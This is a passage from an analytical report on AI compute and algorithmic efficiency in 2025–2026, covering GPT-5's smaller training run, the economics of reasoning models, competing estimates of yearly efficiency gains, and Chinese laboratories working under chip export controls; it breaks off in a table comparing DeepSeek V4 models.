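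## 2025: compute moves from pretraining to reasoning

Some of the better models that customers moved to in 2025 didn't come from bigger training runs. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, was better than February's GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search, but it probably took less compute to train. Until then, each new GPT generation had used about 100 times as much training compute as the last.

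The press had been declaring scaling dead since late 2024, and two very large models seemed to confirm it. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the news site Transformer that OpenAI probably found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model from Anthropic. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, but according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, it wasn't markedly better than GPT-5. These cases are good evidence that a huge training run can't make up for weaker methods, but they don't show as clearly that better methods can replace compute.

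### Why GPT-5 needed a smaller run

OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model, so the comparison relies on outside estimates. Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre and other evidence to estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 35 percent utilisation, this is about 1 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The evidence on GPT-5 is less direct. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more, though the exact numbers are uncertain. It adds that most leading models of the previous two and a half years had used less than about three times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4 reportedly took 25,000 A100s and 90 to 100 days, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the same utilisation. Three times that is still below the low estimate for GPT-4.5.

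Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the stages that follow. They then developed reinforcement learning methods for reasoning, like the one DeepSeek used for R1. With these methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute.

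Suppose a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. Tripling the pretraining budget would add $400 million, while tripling the post-training budget would add only $4 million. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods could match the original model's performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, cutting the total about ninefold, from $202 million to $22 million. The dollar figures are illustrative, and the tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data.

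OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too long, because reinforcement learning on a large model requires many slow experiments and a lot of suitable training problems. OpenAI had reason to hurry, since Anthropic was ahead in coding and customers had expected a GPT-5 since 2023.

A shortage of chips was also part of the reason for the smaller run. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly what the old pattern implied for GPT-5, would have occupied about half of them for three months. The company needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. He also pointed out that training a model 100 times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold a year, which he considered unrealistic.

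### What a reasoning model costs to use

Reasoning models write much more text per answer, and each extra token takes another forward pass. Epoch AI found that turning on "extended thinking" made Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

The table compares a hypothetical ordinary model with a reasoning model that used a tenth of the training compute. It assumes the two perform equally well and the reasoning model writes 15 times as much text. A tenfold cut in training compute makes the model only about 3.2 times smaller, because the developer reduces both the parameters and the training data.

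| | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 320 billion | 100 billion |
| Training tokens | 16 trillion | 5 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Tokens per answer | 500 | 7,500 |
| Compute per answer (2N per token) | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |

Each answer from the reasoning model takes 4.7 times as much compute, an extra 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The developer saved 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training, so the extra inference uses up that saving after about 23 billion answers. A service that gave a billion such answers a day would reach that point in less than a month. The smaller training run therefore reduces total compute if the model has few users, but can increase it if the model is popular.

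Customers pay by the token, so longer answers cost them more. The investment site INDmoney lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $20 per million output tokens. At that price, a 500-token answer costs 1 cent and a 7,500-token answer costs 15 cents.

### A tenfold gain, on some tests

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, August 2025) estimates how much reasoning improves a model. It gives the estimate as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to rise to match an improvement made without extra compute.

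They first fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. They then took a reasoning model's score and read off the curve how much pretraining an ordinary model would need to reach it. Finally, they divided by the compute of the ordinary model from which the reasoning model probably came:

compute-equivalent gain = pretraining compute needed for the reasoning model's score / compute of the ordinary model

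OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Estimates for Anthropic's models ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. The reasoning models probably used less than 20 percent more training compute than the ordinary ones.

The tenfold figure overstates the gain in training efficiency, because the reasoning models also used more compute for each answer. Ho and Berg tried to separate the two effects by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The reasoning training and the longer answers contributed about equally, so if the total gain was tenfold, each contributed a factor of a little over three.

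The estimate also depends on guesses about which models to compare. Ho and Berg treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, although Anthropic may have made other changes. They had few data points, and some models' training data may have included test questions. Progress in pretraining could have made the fitted curve too steep, in which case they underestimated the gain from reasoning.

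Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the tests in Epoch AI's collection, but it raised scores by more than five percentage points on most of the others. The gains were among the smallest on GeoBench, in which a model guesses a photograph's location, and on a test of creative fiction. OpenAI reportedly also found little benefit for personal writing when it compared an early version of o1 with GPT-4o.

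Ho and Berg think that the need for checkable answers, which also limited R1's training, is part of the explanation, but that ease of checking doesn't predict the result on any particular test. Reasoning models also did well on a test of open-ended creative answers, where several of them beat GPT-4.5. Most benchmarks use questions with checkable answers, so a gain on nine tenths of them probably overstates how widely reasoning helps in ordinary work.

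### Most of the compute goes to experiments

A smaller final training run does not imply less need for compute, because most compute spending goes to other things. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on compute for inference in 2024 and about $5 billion on compute for research and development. Only about $500 million of that research and development spending went to the final training runs of released models, including GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

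The total combines $3 billion that OpenAI classed as training compute with an estimated $2 billion for research. The underlying figures come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last months of the year. The inference figure leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that published their accounts when they went public.

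| Company | Spending on research and development compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

These are shares of spending, and the final run's share of the calculations is probably higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

If most of the expense is in finding out what works, a company that copies a successful method can avoid much of it. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to devote a larger share to final runs. Data from three companies are too limited to settle whether they were right. MiniMax fits the prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about 12 percent without its video models.

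For GPT-5, the compute used for experiments matters more than the compute used for the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI concludes that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though the final run took less. OpenAI's larger research programme produced the methods that made the smaller run possible.

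Data centres also kept growing while final training runs did not. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that by December 2025 a single site could do the equivalent of more than 20 GPT-4 training runs a month. At that rate, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take less than three months.

### Cheaper capabilities, more expensive frontier models

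The price of a fixed capability fell quickly over the same period. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks by multiplying the tokens each model used by the price per token. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score on science and mathematics tests fell by a factor of five to ten per year. Their more limited data on software engineering pointed to a similar rate.

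To isolate the contribution of better methods, the study looked at models that any company can download and run, since competition should keep their price close to the cost of running them. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, it attributed about a threefold drop in price each year to better algorithms. Cheaper hardware and stronger competition account for the rest of the decline.

Epoch AI had earlier found much faster declines, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the test and the level of performance. That study measured the price per token, which misses the extra tokens that newer models write. Epoch AI's latest estimate, by Emberson and Roodman in September 2026, is closer to that of Gundlach and colleagues. They found that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*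 notes that electricity, batteries and DNA sequencing never became cheaper that fast.

But running the best available model became more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were bigger and generated more text. Suppose a frontier model completes a task for $1. A year later, the same performance would cost 10 to 20 cents, but the new frontier model would cost $3 to $18. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles.

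Gundlach and colleagues also measured how much of the progress depended on this extra inference spending. When they held the cost of running the science test constant, scores improved at only about half the usual rate. Extra spending mattered much less for mathematics and software engineering, perhaps because reinforcement learning had improved the models without making them more expensive to run.

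### GPT-6 returns to larger runs

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that post-training would soon use as much compute as pretraining. By one estimate, developers could increase compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. In the earlier example, the $2 million spent on post-training would grow to $20 million after four months, matching pretraining, and to $200 million after eight. Tripling post-training would then be expensive. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use much more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless developers ran short of training data or suitable reinforcement learning problems.

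The forecast was right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and described it as its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The chips were from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*.

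OpenAI gave no figure in FLOP. A Blackwell chip's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 2.5 times an H100's, so 100,000 of them would do at least 2.5 times as much calculation as the GPT-4.5 cluster in the same time. At 35 percent utilisation they would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 130 days. You had not expected a pretraining run of that size until 2027.

The larger run seems to have helped. Aidan Clark, a researcher at OpenAI, said that tests during pretraining showed a bigger improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra than from earlier models to Sol (Franzen 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). But OpenAI also changed its methods and used earlier models to help supervise the training, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits a combination of pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work.

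A stronger model can also need less time for each task. On a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. Astra isn't necessarily cheaper to use, because INDmoney lists its output tokens at $50 per million, 2.5 times Sol's price. If Astra's token use fell in proportion to its time, each task would still cost about a third more than with Sol.

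OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. That is hard to reconcile with later tests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees. If Brockman is right, though, OpenAI still relied on its largest training run to reach AGI.

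The evidence suggests that AI developers used compute differently in 2025 but didn't need less of it. GPT-5 shows that better methods can advance the frontier for at least one release without a larger final run, which saves compute on that run. But OpenAI nearly doubled its research compute while making GPT-5, and it returned to larger runs within about a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, with Anthropic's reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This spending shows that the developers who knew most about the new methods still expected more compute to be worth paying for, though it doesn't prove that all of the extra compute was necessary.

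## 2025 to 2026: where the efficiency gains come from

An efficiency gain can replace hardware only if developers would get it without adding hardware. Most forecasts assume they would, because they multiply compute by an efficiency factor that grows at the same rate regardless of the size of training runs. The main challenge to this assumption is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the progress in pretraining methods since 2012 came from two scale-dependent changes, meaning changes that save more compute the larger the training run. If they are right, developers who had stopped adding compute would have missed much of the progress.

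### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with a Transformer that had 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component with an older one, retrained the model, and measured how many times as much compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That ratio is the modern component's compute-equivalent gain.

| Modern component | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers inside the network before each main operation, not after | 1.87× |
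| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Newer schedules for the size of the adjustments | Under 1.05× |

Researchers usually multiply such gains together. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components of the modern Transformer at once, which produced something close to the original 2017 version. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient as the reverted one, but the measured figure was only 1.33. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the older type of network it replaced. Multiplication predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

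They attribute this to the parts of a model being suited to one another. An old component works badly among parts designed for its successor, so putting back only that component makes the successor look more valuable than it was. The exact figures are uncertain. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the gains were 2.7-fold and 5.9-fold, but both were still smaller than you would get by multiplying the separate gains.

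Some improvements were too hard to test on such small models, so the researchers used estimates from other studies: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives a total gain of about 76-fold. The 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated the gain at 22,000-fold, about 290 times as much.

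### Two lines with different slopes

To explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a Transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. They trained Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. After subtracting a floor of 1.9 from the loss L, they fitted a power law to each:

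Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

On a chart with logarithmic scales, each equation is a straight line that slopes down as compute increases. The horizontal distance between the lines shows how much more compute the LSTM needs to reach a given loss. If the exponents were equal, the lines would be parallel and the gain would be the same at every scale. Because the Transformer's line is steeper, the lines move apart. Setting the two losses equal shows how fast, with C as the Transformer's compute:

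LSTM compute / Transformer compute ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The table applies the fitted equations at several scales.

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 3.47 | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6× |
| 10¹⁷ | 2.26 | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 37× |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.47 | 2 × 10²¹ | 220× |
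| 10²¹ | 0.96 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,300× |

These gains differ slightly from the published ones (7.9-fold at a loss of 3.4 above the floor and 29-fold at 2.5) because the exponents are rounded. The largest LSTMs in the experiments used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the LSTM figures below the first row are extrapolations.

Improvements to Transformers since 2017 barely changed the slope. The 2017-style model has an exponent of 0.089, and Gundlach and colleagues treat its line as parallel to the modern one. They also found little difference in slope between AdamW and plain gradient descent. But even small differences matter in a long extrapolation. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, the equation for the modern Transformer implies a gain over LSTMs of about 3,600-fold, while the equation for the 2017-style model implies a gain of about 1,400-fold.

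### Dividing compute between parameters and data

The second scale-dependent change did not involve a new network design. Training compute is about 6ND, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more parameters (N) and more training tokens (D). In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on parameters:

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

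DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, which contradicted earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues. Later researchers traced the disagreement partly to the small size of the models in that earlier work and to parameters left out of its count.

At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the two rules lead to very different models:

| | Kaplan rule | Chinchilla rule |
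|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50 billion | 5.8 billion |
| Training tokens | 43 billion | 373 billion |

Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla loss equation is correct and calculated how much compute the Kaplan rule wastes. At 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules work equally well. The Chinchilla rule needs 3.7 times less compute at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 7 times less at 10²³ FLOP. The calculation also assumes that developers followed the Kaplan rule before 2022, but for many models nobody outside the developer knows whether they did.

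In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) suggests that the correction took two years because it made little difference until training runs were huge, and because finding the mistake required a series of expensive runs. If so, developers needed more compute both to discover this improvement and to benefit from it.

### Adding up to 3,360-fold

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated all the gains to 2023 levels of compute. Because the gains multiply, the team compared them by logarithm, which is the same as counting the doublings each one contributed.

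| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352× | 72% |
| From the Kaplan to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and smaller changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent. The total is equivalent to a 2.1-fold gain each year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 2.8-fold for the 22,000-fold estimate. The total falls short of that estimate by a factor of 6.5, which is unexplained and could come from better data, untested innovations or errors in the slopes. The total also differs between versions of the paper, and is 6,930-fold in the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues submitted to ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

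A developer with little compute benefited far less. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same innovations reduced the compute needed by only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives over ten years. This reverses the earlier finding that algorithms improved faster than chips, but only for very small training runs.

### How the baseline changes the answer

The yearly rate of progress also depends on which old method researchers compare with. If they train a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers of the same design, each with more compute than the last, the models seem to become more efficient every year compared with LSTMs. The gain over LSTMs grows with compute, and the compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the gain rises by about 63 percent a year. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the same models have a constant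 twofold gain, so their yearly progress is zero.

Both figures are correct. The 63 percent is how much more compute an LSTM would need each year to keep up, although nobody has invented anything in the meantime. A forecaster who treats it as a rate of discovery, and assumes it would continue without more compute, is counting growth in compute as progress in methods.

A reader of Byrnes's post doubted that the 2024 study had made this error, because its data include models trained at different dates with similar compute. If the later models were no better than the earlier ones, the fit should in principle show no progress. The reader added that compute rises so closely with time in the data that the results are very noisy. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now accepts in his February 2026 review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that scaling up a handful of innovations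 could explain much of what he measured.

### Gains that grow and gains that shrink

Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated how many efficiency gains depend on scale. Drawing on earlier studies, they assigned mixture-of-experts a fixed gain of at most twofold. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and found that mixture-of-experts' advantage over dense models rises as a power of compute. They predicted a gain of more than sevenfold at 10²² FLOP for a design that uses about 3 percent of its experts for each token.

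To check the prediction, Ant Group trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute. If Gundlach and colleagues had counted a 7-fold gain from mixture-of-experts instead of a 2-fold one, their total would rise to almost 12,000-fold, within a factor of two of the 2024 estimate. But Ant Group's design dates from 2025, so developers probably didn't get a gain that large from mixture-of-experts by 2023.

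Other gains shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer alternatives to AdamW, many of which their inventors had described as twice as fast. The best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. Many of the original claims relied on comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Adjusting one setting in a widely used AdamW recipe doubled its speed.

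Careful selection of training data may also matter less at scale. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, with five filtered versions. Small models did better with filtered data, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample after enough passes through it. Larger models could learn something even from documents with shuffled words.

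Mohri and colleagues predict that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their version of Common Crawl could beat training on a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is a thousand times more compute than a 10²⁷ FLOP training run, so filtering is still worthwhile today. But the best filter becomes looser at much lower levels of compute. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that, as compute rises, the best option shifts from keeping the top 3 percent of one dataset towards keeping the top 10 percent.

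These results complicate the claim that efficiency depends on scale. Some methods show their value only in large training runs, while others look good in small experiments but lose their advantage at larger scale. A developer with little compute can therefore easily pick the wrong method.

### Better data or better models?

Data could account for much of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues left out. An experiment published in September 2026 separated the effect of data from that of model recipes by pairing public recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from the same years. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked from Reddit to huge, heavily filtered web collections. The researchers trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

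At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data alone gave a 12.0-fold gain and better model design alone gave a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both together gave about a 15-fold gain over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so this experiment also shows that a combined gain can be smaller than the product of the gains measured one at a time.

The experimenters think model research mattered mainly because it made large amounts of compute usable. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or slow down severely. Many of the best-known advances solved these problems, and a small experiment can't measure the value of those advances because the problems don't arise in small models. If this is right, much of the research on model design has made large clusters more useful to developers, which increases the demand for hardware.

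The data gains may not last either. The experimenters suspect that careful selection matters less for larger models, in line with Mohri and colleagues' results. There is also a limit to how much better a selection can get, and most of the datasets they compared are different selections from the same web pages. They did not test data written by experts or by other models.

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) gives another reason not to credit the whole gain to better text. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, used about a tenth of the training tokens to match the smallest version of GPT-2 on a test of common sense. But OpenAI had probably trained GPT-2 on the same pages many times, and a model learns less from repeated text than from fresh text. Gundlach suspects that better text alone, at a fixed dataset size, accounted for only a factor of 2 to 4.

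Distillation shows how a data gain can depend on compute that isn't counted. Ho's review for Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of a larger model's abilities and took 3 percent as much compute to train. This is a gain of more than thirtyfold only if the compute used to train the larger model is left out.

### From 1.3-fold to tenfold a year

Estimates of the yearly gain differ so widely partly because researchers measure different things.

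Gundlach also analysed the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible on eight H100s. The data and the target loss are fixed, so entrants can't win by adding compute. Combined with the history of GPT-2 replications, the results suggest a 1.6-fold gain in compute efficiency each year from 2019 to 2026. Including changes in data and in how developers use it would raise the estimate to about 2.2-fold a year. Some of the winning tricks probably work only at this scale or in this competition.

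Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked at much larger models. They combined scores from 38 tests into a single measure of ability for 179 models. They then assumed that ability rises with the logarithm of compute:

ability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. From three generations of Meta's Llama models, they estimated an average k of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of

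e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 a year

The result depends heavily on the slope k. The yearly gain is 4-fold with the slope for Llama 2 and 20-fold with the flatter slope for Llama 3.1, and the full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. With a flatter slope, compute appears to help less, so the estimated gain from better methods is larger. The equation also uses the same k at every scale, which assumes the lines are parallel. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little data to test that assumption.

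The tenfold yearly gain applied earlier to Cotra's anchors is Ho's best guess in his review. He bases it on several studies, including one by Aaron Scher, which found that the compute needed to reach a known ability falls by a median of 16-fold a year. Comparisons between a few models can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 240-million-fold.

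Ho is also uneasy about his own figure. Almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so a tenfold yearly gain would mean methods had become a million times more efficient. He doesn't think the differences between the two models' designs could explain this. He attributes much of the gain to better data and to the growing benefits of a few scale-dependent innovations, though he isn't sure that even these explain a gain that large.

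Byrnes is more sceptical. He estimates that apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning methods have contributed less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He counts data, longer texts and reasoning separately. He also thinks Amodei's estimate of fourfold a year counts some hardware progress twice. For example, when a company buys more chips, its utilisation may fall from 60 to 40 percent because the chips spend longer exchanging data. If its engineers restore utilisation to 60 percent, training becomes 1.5 times as fast. Counting this as an efficiency gain while also counting the new chips at 60 percent utilisation would count the same improvement twice.

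Byrnes supports his view with nanochat, a small model that Karpathy trained for $73 and that performs about as well as GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 in 2019. He suggests that the 600-fold saving could come from these four sources:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning methods) × 2.5 (better use of chips) × 8 (data) = 600

Byrnes admits that the breakdown is a guess, and he has no experience training language models. A critic pointed out that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot use many techniques that Gundlach and colleagues never tested. A member of Gundlach's team replied that most of these techniques appeared after 2023, the last year their study covers. After such comments, Byrnes raised his estimate from 3–5x to 10x.

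| Source | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Learning methods after the Transformer, since 2018 | About 1.3× |
| September 2026 experiment | Data and model design at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.57× |
| Gundlach | Small models with fixed data, 2019–2026 | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining as compute grew, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Test scores of leading models | 6× (1× to 50×) |
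| Epoch AI (Ho's review) | All training | 10× (2× to 50×) |

The lower figures come mostly from small models. They are closer to what better methods achieve when compute stays fixed, but they miss any gain that appears only at large scale. The higher figures describe the models that matter commercially, but they combine the effects of better methods, better data and growing compute. So a forecaster can't assume the tenfold rate would continue if developers stopped adding chips.

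### How much can tiny experiments show?

The largest Transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and they extrapolated to a scale 65,000 times larger. To test how much the extrapolation matters, they made the difference between the two slopes 25 percent smaller or larger while keeping the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain throughout that range, so that conclusion is much more reliable than the estimate of 3,360-fold.

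Ho objects that the scale-dependence might not hold at larger scales. The two lines could become parallel beyond the range of the experiments, and nobody would know without training large LSTMs. On the other hand, Gundlach and colleagues trained their models on passages of only 128 tokens. Transformers can directly access earlier parts of a long text, so longer passages might have increased their advantage.

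The LSTM may also have had an unfair disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modern redesign of the LSTM reaches a lower loss than Transformers for the same compute. This doesn't contradict the historical comparison, since no such design was available in 2012, but it suggests that the flat slope is specific to the old LSTMs and that researchers could have improved it without switching to Transformers.

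Whitfill showed that statistical studies of published models can go badly wrong if the laboratories with the best methods also choose different amounts of data. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments avoid this problem because the researchers chose each model's method and amount of data themselves.

The largest omission is everything after pretraining. Reasoning models, reinforcement learning and AI agents have produced much of the progress since 2024, but nobody has published comparable scaling lines for them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on checkable problems is probably scale-dependent too. As with R1, the training works only if the model can already solve some of the problems, and small models improve less from it than large ones. Forethought calls this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

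### Progress at a fixed amount of compute

Forethought uses the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper to estimate how much more efficient pretraining would have become if compute had not grown. With the actual growth in compute, pretraining became 21,400 times more efficient. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, which is still considerable and about half as large on a logarithmic scale. But nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from a single invention, the Transformer, and it would be hard to predict when another will come.

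The earlier projection was that efficiency alone, rising threefold a year, would increase effective compute a hundredfold in about four years. At the NanoGPT speedrun's rate of 1.6-fold a year, it would take almost ten. Neither rate is a good forecast for the frontier, but the slower one was at least measured where compute didn't grow.

A halt in compute growth wouldn't undo past gains. A developer whose largest training run stayed at 10²⁶ FLOP would keep the full advantage of Transformers at that scale, but would miss the greater advantage that larger runs would bring. It might also miss new methods because, as Forethought points out, a method whose benefit grows with scale is easier to notice in a large experiment. An idea that reduces compute needs threefold today might reduce them a hundredfold in a later year's training runs, but without those runs, researchers could discard it as a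 minor improvement.

The best evidence that AI can progress without much more training compute comes from 2025, when models improved even though training compute grew little. Ho thinks better data explains this progress more easily than methods whose benefits depend on scale do. However, OpenAI's spending on research compute nearly doubled that year.

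## 2025 to 2026: what laboratories short of chips achieved

OpenAI could nearly double its research compute because it could get the chips. Chinese laboratories had more trouble getting chips because US export controls restrict which ones American companies may sell to them. The controls are therefore a rough natural experiment in AI progress with limited hardware.

Chinese laboratories have had far less compute than American ones. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent to China. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Chinese laboratories still added chips, though, so their results show the effect of slower growth in compute rather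 than no growth.

Other differences between the two countries make the results hard to interpret. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) says that some Chinese laboratories rely on smuggled chips and Nvidia chips rented abroad, so they may have more compute than the official rules suggest. They may also train on the outputs of American models. Both practices would make the laboratories look more efficient than they are.

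Chinese laboratories are also short of money, which would hold them back even if they could buy any chip they wanted. According to ChinaTalk, Gulf investors have put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, and about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI.

### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 in two sizes, Pro and Flash, and described them in a technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The table compares them with V3.2, an update of V3. The training figures in the V3.2 column are V3's, the compute figures are 6ND estimates, and the scores are for the models before post-training.

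| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
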